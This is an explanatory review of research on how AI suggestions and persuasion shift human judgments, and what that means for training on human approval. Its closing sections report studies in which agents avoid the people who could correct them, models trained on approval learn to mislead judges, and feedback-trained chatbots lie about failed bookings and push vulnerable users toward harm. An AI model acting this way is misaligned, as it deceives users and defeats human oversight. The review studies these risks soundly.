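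Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. It says the researchers' explanation is that people persuade themselves by writing the biased view in their own text. That may be part of the explanation, but Particle.news reports that people's opinions shifted even when they did not accept the suggested text, so writing out the AI's words can't be all of it. People also don't have to feel pushed to be influenced. The writers interviewed for *Reactive Writers* (2026) felt in control of their text while they accepted opinionated suggestions, and one who disagreed with the assistant accepted a few while thinking about how to delete them.

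### Political persuasion

Chatbots can also be instructed to persuade people. A single message from a language model has a small effect. In the three experiments of *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, it moved policy support by about 2 to 4 points on a 101-point scale. Conversations have a larger effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again.

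After a persuasive conversation, agreement was 9.4 points higher on average than in a control group that had none, and 15.2 points higher among people who had disagreed at the start. For someone starting at the midpoint of the scale, 9.4 points is about a fifth of the way to full agreement. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. Training a model for persuasion or prompting it to present facts and evidence added more, and the persuasive conversations were the ones with many checkable claims.

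Voters' choices of candidate moved less. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025), 2,306 citizens in the American experiment said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked to a chatbot that supported one of the two, knowing it would try to persuade them. People who already favoured the chatbot's candidate became slightly firmer in their support, and opponents moved further towards that candidate. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale after about six minutes, roughly four times the average effect of the political advertisements that researchers tested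 in 2016 and 2020. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger.

More recent models have been more persuasive than human experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved people's policy attitudes by 8.3 points, and AI systems moved them 4.6 points more. The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human.

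The same project also measured donations of real money. People who talked to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, about Save the Children gave the charity 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had chatted about something neutral. Professional fundraisers raised donations by 7 pence. The effect on donations is harder to attribute to politeness towards the experimenter, because donors gave up money they could have kept.

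### Beliefs or preferences?

In these political experiments, a single rating of agreement with a policy combines what people want with what they think the policy will do. Suppose a man wants shorter hospital waits, and a chatbot convinces him that a new tax will bring them. His support for the tax goes up, but his wants haven't changed, and he still has his private signal about them. His answer about the tax now includes the chatbot's claim about the tax's effects.

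Much of the persuasion seems to come from claims of fact, so a good part of the measured shift is probably in people's views about how to get what they want, rather than in what they ultimately want. If the claims were reliable, people would be choosing better means to the same ends, and the shift might be an improvement, but the claims were often unreliable. When Hackenburg and colleagues prompted a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under their other prompts.

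The question about social media's effect on society also mostly concerns a belief. Candidate choice is a preference, but it rests on beliefs about the candidates. Ratings of sitcoms and jokes are the purest measure of preference here, because people are judging only their own enjoyment. The experiments that used these ratings are also the smallest and oldest.

### Moral judgments and confidants

Two projects from 2026 come closer to people's values and personal lives. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. A chatbot then argued for leniency if a person's rating was above the midpoint of the nine-point scale, and for strictness if it was below. The average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 where the chatbot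 argued for leniency and rose from 3.19 to 4.44 where it argued for strictness, though only 26 people contributed to the second comparison.

One weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, and extreme ratings tend to move that way on a second attempt anyway. The average rating of scenarios that people did not debate with the persuasive chatbot stayed level, but it began near the midpoint, so falls in high ratings and rises in low ones would have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report further checks that ruled out this drift as the explanation. I would still want a larger experiment, with the direction of the argument chosen at random, before relying on the size of the effect.

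In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants recalled an emotional experience, said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human, and then chatted about it for five minutes with one or the other, assigned at random. Afterward, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI to discuss a future experience, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

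Judging by the sample sizes behind the published tests, most of the 25-point gap after the five-minute conversations seems to come from people who talked to a human and then wanted to do so again, rather than from the AI changing people's preferences. About 68% of the people assigned to an AI had chosen an AI at the outset, so their average hardly changed. In the group assigned to a human, the share who preferred an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. The comparison is approximate because the wording of the question changed slightly between the two occasions.

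People who had first asked for a human were more likely to choose an AI next time if they had talked to an AI, and people generally found the AI more supportive than they had expected. They may have learned something about AI support by trying it. That would be a preference shift, meaning a change in what a person actually prefers, but the person would have good grounds for it.

### How long the shifts last

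Some researchers questioned people again, weeks or months after a single session.

| What researchers measured | Source | Time since the session | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgments | Teng and colleagues | 2 weeks | the whole shift |
| British policy attitudes | Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 1 month | 36–42% of the shift |
| Candidate preference and voting intention | Lin and colleagues | more than 1 month | about a third of the shift |
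| Donations to charity | Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | about 4.5 months | no detectable effect |
| British policy attitudes | Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | 5–10 months | 1.9 of 12.9 points |

The shifts faded substantially, except in the moral judgments, which come from only 47 people who returned. The effect of the human persuaders in the 2026 experiments also faded, from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could no longer distinguish from zero. The small part of the AI's effect that remained rules out the explanation that people were only telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since they would have had little reason to keep that up ten months later.

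An average of 1.9 points could mean that nearly everyone kept a small part of the shift, or that most people went back to their old view while a few changed their minds for good. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use people's judgments as a check. In either case, the influence is strongest in answers collected right after a conversation, which is when developers often collect ratings.

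Even this evidence is missing for recommender systems. Adomavicius and colleagues did not ask viewers again later, without a prediction on the screen, how much they had liked the show. If the prediction changed only what viewers reported, not how much they liked the show, the effect might have vanished by the next day.

### Repeated exposure

Most people who use a recommender or chatbot use it repeatedly, but few experiments have followed people over repeated use. Shi, Fang and colleagues worked with OpenAI on a study in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants' preferences for discussing personal matters shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations had turned personal.

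In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a language model on five consecutive days. Some used a version that remembered earlier conversations, some used one with a profile drawn from a questionnaire, and the rest used one with no personal information. Whichever version people had, repeated use was the main thing that changed how close they felt to the AI and how competent and useful they found it. Seeking advice from the AI also influenced how willing they said they were to ask other people for advice.

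Neither study included a group that didn't use AI. Akbulut and colleagues can compare their three versions with confidence, but a change that appears in all three might come from talking to the AI or from answering similar questions five days in a row. In the 28-day study, the researchers randomly assigned people to discuss personal topics, other topics or anything they liked, so they could compare the effects of different conversations but not the effect of using ChatGPT versus not using it.

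We cannot infer the effect of years of use from single sessions, because it depends on how much of each shift lasts until the next session. Suppose every session moves a person a fifth of the remaining distance to the system's position. If nothing fades between sessions, ten sessions take them almost 90% of the way. If each shift disappears before the next session, they never get more than a fifth of the way. The follow-ups suggest that part of a conversation's effect remains after a month, and regular users talk to a chatbot far more often than that, so the shifts could add up. But people may stop responding to arguments they have heard before, or run out of loosely held opinions to change. None of these experiments compared people exposed to the same slant for months with people who had not encountered it, so the influence weight of a long-term user is unknown.

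## Do people still catch a system's mistakes after it has influenced them?

As long as the influence weight is below 1, a person's answer keeps some of her own view, so it could still reveal that the system is wrong. In practice, this requires her to object more often when the system is wrong than when it is right. A reviewer who rejects a tenth of answers at random will reject about a tenth of the mistakes, but her rejections won't help anyone tell which answers were mistaken.

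Who can catch a mistake also depends on what it is about. If a recommender lists a three-hour film as ninety minutes long, the mistake is factual, and anyone can find it by timing the film. If it predicts that a viewer will love a film that bores her, the mistake is about her preferences, and she may be the only person who can check. Researchers can study factual mistakes by planting a wrong answer and counting how many people reject it. Even then, as Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, they can score a person and an AI system working together only afterwards, against a record of the truth. Experiments on preferences rarely have such a record, so they use a weaker standard, such as a person's own earlier choice or the judgments of people who saw no AI output.

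### Planted mistakes in a chatbot's answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. A third of them worked alone. The others could consult a chatbot, which gave the right answer to some problems and the tempting one to others, always with a short explanation. They consulted it on just over half of the problems. When it was wrong, those who had consulted it overrode it only 20.2% of the time.

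People caught few of the chatbot's wrong answers, but their objections were still informative because they overrode only 7.3% of the right ones. If half of the chatbot's answers are wrong, an answer that people override has about a 73% chance of being wrong, and one they accept has about a 46% chance. A developer would therefore learn much more from people's objections than from their approval.

People who had never seen the chatbot's answers might not have been better at locating its mistakes. Those who worked alone got 54.2% of the problems wrong, so their answers would have conflicted with more than half of the chatbot's right answers and at least 45.8% of its wrong ones. They would have flagged more of the mistakes, but with so many false alarms that the developer would have learned little from a conflict. The comparison is rough, since people chose when to consult the chatbot and the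 researchers had planted mistakes that people tend to make unaided. Still, it is a counterexample to the claim that influenced judgments are always useless for finding errors.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) chose questions that their AI system almost always got wrong. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer any question.

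Someone who agrees with a wrong answer may have believed it already, so the fairest way to measure the damage is to compare people who had advice with people who had none. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses this kind of comparison for experiments that did not record what people thought beforehand. The table uses a simpler version, and its last column shows the share of correct answers lost when wrong advice was available.

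| Experiment | Correct without AI | Correct with wrong AI advice | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problems (Shaw and Nave) | 45.8% | 31.5% | 31% |
| Film details (Marcoccia and colleagues) | 28% | 10% | 64% |
| The same, with payment for accuracy | 33% | 17% | 48% |
| Film details, later experiment | 28% | 11% | 61% |
| The same, with a reminder of the payment before each question | 27% | 16% | 41% |

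People earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The payment made them consult the AI a little less often, but those who could consult it still did worse than those who could not. In another of the experiments, where the advice appeared automatically, only 7% of answers were correct without payment and 14% with it. Shaw and Nave also paid people and gave them feedback after every problem, but wrong advice still reduced accuracy.

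The AI also made people more confident. Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence in only one experiment. When no money was at stake, it averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, and "I don't know" fell from 17% of responses to 1%. In the other four experiments, people without AI or payment declined to answer 32% to 44% of the time, and people with AI 1% to 6%. Losing these responses may be worse for a developer than the fall in accuracy. Someone who answers "I don't know" is honestly reporting that she has no private signal. If she copies the AI's answer instead, the developer can't tell her response from that of someone who checked the answer and agreed.

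### Doctors and AI predictions

Trained experts might hold on to their own judgments better than people answering trivia questions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of disease. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

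The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its prediction moved their assessments about 18% closer to it, which corresponds to an influence weight near the bottom of the range for recommender systems. Their accuracy did not improve on average. It rose when the AI was confident that the disease was absent, and when the radiologists had been unsure. It fell when the AI's prediction was uncertain, and when the radiologists had been confident that the patient was healthy. An uncertain prediction seems to have moved some of them away from correct judgments.

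Agarwal and colleagues trace this partly to correlation neglect. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they were looking at. They also gave the prediction too little weight overall, even though the AI was usually better than they were, and they still gave up some of their own correct answers because of it.

Their judgments still passed the test for an information advantage. Among X-rays with similar AI predictions, radiologists gave higher probabilities of disease when the specialists considered the disease present. The researchers grouped the predictions into five broad bands, so differences between the AI's predictions within a band could explain some of this gap. But the radiologists could clearly use information the AI lacked. Their average error fell by 4% when they received the patient's clinical notes, vital signs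 and laboratory results, and this benefit did not detectably change when they also saw the AI's prediction.

Other medical experiments have planted errors in the advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones and don't measure how the radiologists would have done without suggestions. In a simulated study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and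 resurgence of humanness*, wrong advice did reduce diagnostic accuracy below the level people reached without advice.

The harm also depends on how much the doctor already knew. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a language model's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that much of this gain disappeared when the model's answers were biased. The physicians who had most to learn from the model were presumably also the least able to tell when it was wrong.

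### Annotators who see a model's suggestions

Developers and researchers often pay people to label text for training or testing models. Having a language model suggest the labels and asking people to review them is cheaper. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment with 410 annotators to test how this affects the labels.

In the main part, annotators read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccination. They marked which of 20 themes each excerpt contained, such as "not wanting to get the virus" or "basing decisions on data". Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Labeling these excerpts is closer to judging preferences than reading an X-ray is, because many of the themes concern what mattered to the speakers, and reasonable readers disagree about them.

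Among annotators who saw no suggestions, the majority chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. Among those who saw GPT-4's suggestions, the majority chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them. Annotators accepted most of the suggestions even in the version that told them the suggestions came from AI.

The annotators seem to have been about as careful as the people who worked alone, since they took at least as much time and failed basic comprehension checks about as often. Some of the extra labels may be improvements, because a reader considering 20 themes can easily overlook one without a suggestion. But nobody can say how many, because the task's only answer key is the judgments of people like these annotators.

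This becomes a serious problem when a developer uses the reviewed labels to grade the model. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, a standard measure from 0 to 1 that rewards a model both for finding the right labels and for avoiding wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, even though its own labels were identical in both comparisons. The score of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

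The suggestions also changed which motives for vaccination appeared common among New Yorkers. Annotators working alone found "basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts, making it the rarest personal motive. With GPT-4's suggestions, they found it in 19, and it tied for second most common. A health department that relied on the AI-assisted labels could badly misjudge why residents chose to get vaccinated, even though five people had reviewed every excerpt.

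### Choice blindness

The annotators were interpreting other people's motives. To test whether people catch mistakes about their own preferences, researchers can record a person's choice and then misreport it to them. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for the failure to notice the false report.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) summarises the earlier experiments. In the first (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), people chose between two faces and then explained their choice, but the researchers sometimes showed them the face they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and many gave confident, detailed reasons for a choice they had not made. In a 2012 survey of moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the answers that the researchers had reversed. In later experiments, swapped faces affected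 people's subsequent choices, and reversed political answers shifted their voting intentions. A false record of someone's preferences can therefore change them.

Wu applied the method to the kind of comparison that RLHF depends on. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better response in each pair. For some pairs, the next page showed only the response they had picked and asked them to justify the choice. Four times per person, it showed the other response instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." People reported 18 of the 200 swaps and did not object to the other 91%. Of the 50 people, 39 missed all four swaps.

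One participant had chosen a response that referred to the planet Venus to explain why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The justification page instead showed the response they had rejected, which described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised this rejected response for its specific and accurate information.

But most people did not do this. Wu used language models to sort the 200 justifications by which response they described, then checked the results by hand.

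| What the justification contained | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit objection to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Details from the response the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details from the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| Only general praise, such as "Good response" | 71 | 35.5% |

Wu attributes the 69 justifications that matched the original choice to implicit memory, meaning that people kept some trace of their choice without realising that the page contradicted it. Some of them may instead have barely looked at the page and written from memory. Either way, their original preference survived, and a developer who read the justifications could have recovered it. Only 42 of the 182 justifications that raised no objection drew on the substitute, so the 91% figure greatly overstates how often the swap replaced the person's own view. Nine participants never objected during the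 task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards.

Many of the original choices probably reflected weak preferences, too. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. People who see little difference between two responses have little reason to remember which one they picked.

More importantly, a hidden swap tests whether people remember a choice, while ordinary persuasion influences the choice itself. Nobody in Wu's experiment tried to change the participants' minds. The website showed them false records of their choices, which a normal annotation site has no reason to do, and their real clicks were still on record. An annotator who picks a response for its confident tone has made a real choice and may remember it perfectly. So 91% is not an estimate of how many mistakes a persuasive system could hide. But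 the experiment does show that a common safeguard, asking people to confirm or explain their earlier answers, is a weak way to check whether those answers were recorded correctly.

### What happens to a model trained on bad labels

Wu also examined whether a developer would notice if many of the recorded choices were wrong. In RLHF, the developer usually trains a reward model, which learns from people's choices to score responses as people would. Wu trained reward models on 160,800 pairs of responses after reversing the recorded choice in a random share of them, then tested the models on 8,552 pairs with unaltered choices.

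Reversing a small share of the labels barely changed accuracy. For the smaller of two models, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed. It reached chance level only at 50%, where the labels contain no information. The average gap between the scores of the better and worse responses shrank much faster. For the smaller model, the gap halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and for the larger model, when about 33% were wrong.

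Wu presents this as a hidden danger, since developers usually monitor accuracy, but it is also partly good news. Random reversals behave like the independent noise in the toy model. Over many thousands of pairs they largely cancel out, so the reward model can still learn which response people tend to prefer, though its predictions become less confident. Wu also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less this selection improved the responses, as scored by a reward model trained on the original labels. With half of the labels reversed, the selected responses were no better than random picks, yet the reward model trained on those labels scored its picks higher as it had more responses to choose from.

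But an AI system's influence is unlikely to be random. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs whose two responses scored closest together, it nearly destroyed the signal. Reversing the 30% with the clearest differences did much less damage. A suggestion or a confident tone is most likely to tip a decision when the choice is close, so errors caused by an AI system's influence could do more harm than the same number of random errors.

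Wu's accuracy figures also came from test labels that nobody had tampered with. If annotators see the same suggestions while labelling both the training and test data, the developer has no labels unaffected by them to compare against, and measured accuracy may go up, as it did for GPT-4 in New York.

### When people do notice

Some people can still tell that something is wrong with a system after it has influenced them. The film raters in *Is seeing believing?* shifted their ratings towards altered predictions, but they could also detect a system that manipulated its predictions. A user who is unsure whether a film deserves three stars or four may follow the prediction. After seeing predictions for many films she knows, she may still realise that the recommender predicts her taste poorly. Asking users what they think of a system as a whole might therefore reveal errors that don't show up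 in their individual ratings.

Strong prior views seem to help people notice errors. People noticed far more reversed moral and political answers than swapped faces or AI responses, although those experiments differed in other ways too. Experience helped the mammogram readers. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short test of reasoning ability followed the chatbot's wrong answers less often, and people who trusted AI more followed them more often. But strong views don't always help. Radiologists who were confident that a patient was healthy did worse once they saw the AI's prediction.

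Experiencing an outcome directly does not always protect people from a prediction's influence. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, predictions affected viewers' ratings of television programmes they had just watched. Experience may help more when it accumulates, as it had for the film raters, because people can then compare many predictions with many outcomes.

Larger errors should be easier to find, even if people resist them no more than small ones. With the joke experiment's influence weight of 0.35, an error of half a star leaves a gap of about a third of a star between the rating and the prediction, which rounding or a bad mood can easily hide. An error of three stars leaves a gap of nearly two stars. It is uncertain whether people also resist large errors more strongly, because the experiment altered predictions by at most 1.5 points.

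People catch a system's mistakes most dependably when they have evidence that did not come from the system, such as the clinical notes that the radiologists received. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users are more likely to defer to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. It also reports that explaining the algorithm's decision does not reliably prevent this and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers.

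Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) saw the same problem in *From Text to Trust* when they added GPT-4's explanations to another AI's recommendations. People predicted either whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from a model that was right 76% of the time, or whether a defendant would reoffend, with help from one that was right 62% of the time. GPT-4 explained how each fact about the person might support the recommendation. The explanations did not significantly improve people's decisions, which is unsurprising because the researchers had asked GPT-4 to justify every recommendation, right or wrong. In a second experiment, they chose which explanations to show by predicting how people would respond to each. People then made better decisions and relied less on wrong recommendations.

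A system's stated confidence can also help people spot its likely mistakes. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) had 110 people judge which colour of dot was most common in a three-second animation, with the help of an AI's answer and its stated confidence. People did better when the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right. A less accurate AI could lead to better decisions than a more accurate one if its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly. But stated confidence can't help people spot mistakes that the system makes with full confidence, like the ones that Shaw and Nave planted.

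Most of these aids work better for facts than for preferences. A doctor can order another test, and a film fan can look up the colour of a uniform. A viewer who wonders whether she really enjoyed a film can only check against a note she made before seeing the prediction, or against her later behaviour, such as whether she chooses to see the sequel.

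## Does training on human approval teach systems to make their errors harder to see?

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose a prediction, a suggestion or a false answer and measured how people reacted to it. In RLHF, people's reactions also change the system, because developers reward the outputs people approve of. If some outputs win approval by swaying the people who judge them, training makes those outputs more common.

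### How approval selects for persuasion

Suppose a chatbot drafts several answers to each question. A reward model trained on people's choices scores the answers, and the developer uses the scores to make high-scoring answers more common. An answer can score well because it is good or because its wording makes it seem better than it is. Training depends only on the score, so it reinforces both kinds of answer.

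How much training on approval reinforces quality and how much it reinforces wording depends on how the drafts differ. Let an answer's score be Q + M, where Q is the score it deserves and M is what its wording adds. Suppose Q and M vary independently across drafts and follow normal distributions, with a variance of 4 for Q and 1 for M. If a draft scores 5 points above the mean, on average 4 of those points come from quality and 1 from wording, so the developer is mostly selecting better answers. But suppose the question is so hard that all the drafts are about equally bad, and the variance of Q is only 0.25. If a draft scores 1 point above the mean, on average 0.2 points come from quality and 0.8 from wording. Training on approval should therefore distort judgments most on tasks where the chatbot can do little to improve its answers.

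A chatbot can learn to mislead people without intending to. If raters more often prefer answers that cite a statistic, whether or not the statistic is real, training will make the chatbot cite more statistics. Training also favours wording that persuades most raters, so they make the same error, and collecting more ratings won't average it out.

### Choosing whom to ask

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analysed a more extreme case, in which an agent learns its goal from people while already pursuing it. Their example is a child who asks a parent which career to aim for and accepts whatever the parent answers. Success comes more easily in banking, so the child can expect a reward of 10 if the goal turns out to be banking and 1 if it is medicine. A child who wants the highest reward, and knows that the mother will say "banker" and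 the father "doctor", will ask the mother. The child nominally learns the goal from a parent but determines the answer by choosing whom to ask.

The formal definitions use a reward function R, which scores every way events could go, and a policy π, which is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The agent uses its experience to assign each candidate R a probability of being the right one. The expected reward function, E(R | π), is the average of the candidates weighted by those probabilities, taken over everything that might happen under π. The learning process is riggable if the agent's actions can push E(R | π) in a chosen direction, and unriggable if E(R | π) is the same for every policy. It is uninfluenceable if the right R depends only on facts about the world that the agent cannot change, so the agent's actions can help it discover the right R but can't affect which R is right.

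| What the child knows about the parents | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, with even odds on either career | 50% | 50% | uninfluenceable |
| Each answers independently, with even odds | 50% | 50% | unriggable, but the child can influence it |
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | riggable |

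Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced. If the parents answer independently, the child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing which parent to ask. But when the parents disagree, that choice decides the career.

An unriggable process can even let an agent reverse its goal. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides which side it plays, and it normally gets a reward if that side wins. Before the toss, it may swap the goals so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. The chance that the goal is a win for white is one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But the agent can expect more reward if it swaps, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one. A developer who checked only whether the agent had shifted its goal on average would find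 nothing wrong.

Riggable processes can produce behaviour that is worse by every goal under consideration. If the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because 9 points as a banker is more than 1 point as a doctor. Asking the father and then becoming a banker anyway would have scored one point more by both the banking goal and the medical one.

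Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents to move around a small grid. Collecting money earned 10 points if the goal was banking, collecting a stethoscope earned 1 point if it was medicine, and each step cost 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned to ask neither. Without an answer, it treated the two goals as equally likely, so it took the money for an apparent reward of 4.9. It scored −0.1 by the goal that either parent would have given it. This is probably the most worrying of the examples for anyone who hopes to correct an AI system, because the agent increased its apparent reward by avoiding the people who could have corrected it.

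If a person's verdict on an answer depends on its phrasing, a system can determine the verdict by choosing the phrasing, much as a child can choose which of two disagreeing parents to ask. The theory assumes that agents can predict how the learning process will respond to their actions and that they plan accordingly. A chatbot in training might develop similar behaviour through selection alone, without planning.

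### Wrong answers that people accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in experiments with people. They used RLHF to train small language models to pick one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for it, and to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students with programming experience judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

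The training raised approval but barely changed how often the outputs were correct.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, reward model trained on this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passage questions, reward model trained on general chatbot comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
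| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first row, people misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than random guessing. A developer could in principle reverse such verdicts, but would first have to learn from another source that the verdicts were unreliable.

People spent at least as much time on the models' outputs after training as before. The trained models' arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Their programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed the few tests that the students wrote to check them. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

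However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the code. The training software had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from them. The reward model did not receive the passages, so it could not tell right answers from wrong ones. In terms of the calculation above, the setup had removed nearly all the variation in Q that the training could detect, which left persuasive wording as the main way to raise the score.

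Chandna and colleagues reran the setup from the table's second row with complete passages, a newer model and more realistic prompts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They blame the missing text for the original result. But when they kept the newer model and cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the choice of model or prompts must matter too. They did not rerun the other two setups or repeat the study with human judges. In the programming task, the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

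Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because human judges often can't check everything either. That is true of some real tasks, but the paper had presented its method as a standard one, and few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it cannot answer. The experiment is best read as evidence about what happens when neither the model nor the source of the reward can tell what is right. We can learn little from it about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Its critics do not dispute the general danger, and one of them, Micah Carroll, had already helped demonstrate it in a different setting.

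### Training on feedback from users

That demonstration came from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind companies collect from users for free, with other language models playing the users. The main chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in almost every setting. In each round, the researchers collected ratings of its conversations and trained it to produce more of what earned a thumbs-up.

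Within a few rounds, the chatbot had learned harmful behaviors. When simulated users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, it encouraged them. Users could not see when a booking tool failed, and the chatbot told them the booking had gone through. It also learned to agree with political opinions, however extreme.

In those runs, every user rewarded the bad behaviour. The researchers then repeated the therapy conversations with a group of users in which only 2% would reward harmful encouragement. Each user's background description hinted at how easily led they were. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with the vulnerable users. The other 98% of users would give honest and informative ratings, but only of conversations in which nothing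 was wrong.

The harmful chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, improved some test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking, which is harder to recognise as a fault. The chatbot's written reasoning did not reliably reveal the problem either, because it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

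The simulation limits what we can conclude about real people. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they call their own assumptions in one setting unrealistic. They showed that training can teach a system to find a small group of users whose approval is easy to win, but not how many real users are like that.

### When the ratings are honest

Training on approval can also go wrong when nobody has been misled. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied how a model's own outputs shape the comparisons later used to train it. They built a model to give two kinds of answer to certain prompts. The good answers mentioned "AI", often irrelevantly, and the poor answers did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, in place of human raters.

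In 41.21% of the resulting pairs, the preferred answer mentioned AI and the other did not, while the reverse was true in only 0.12%. When people judged the answers, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%. The raters did not favor the word itself. In a separate check using answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without it 79.4% of the time. But the comparisons recorded only which answer won, and the reward model trained on them scored the answer with the word higher in 76.9% of otherwise similar pairs. After reinforcement learning, the share of answers that mentioned AI rose from 19.4% to nearly 100%.

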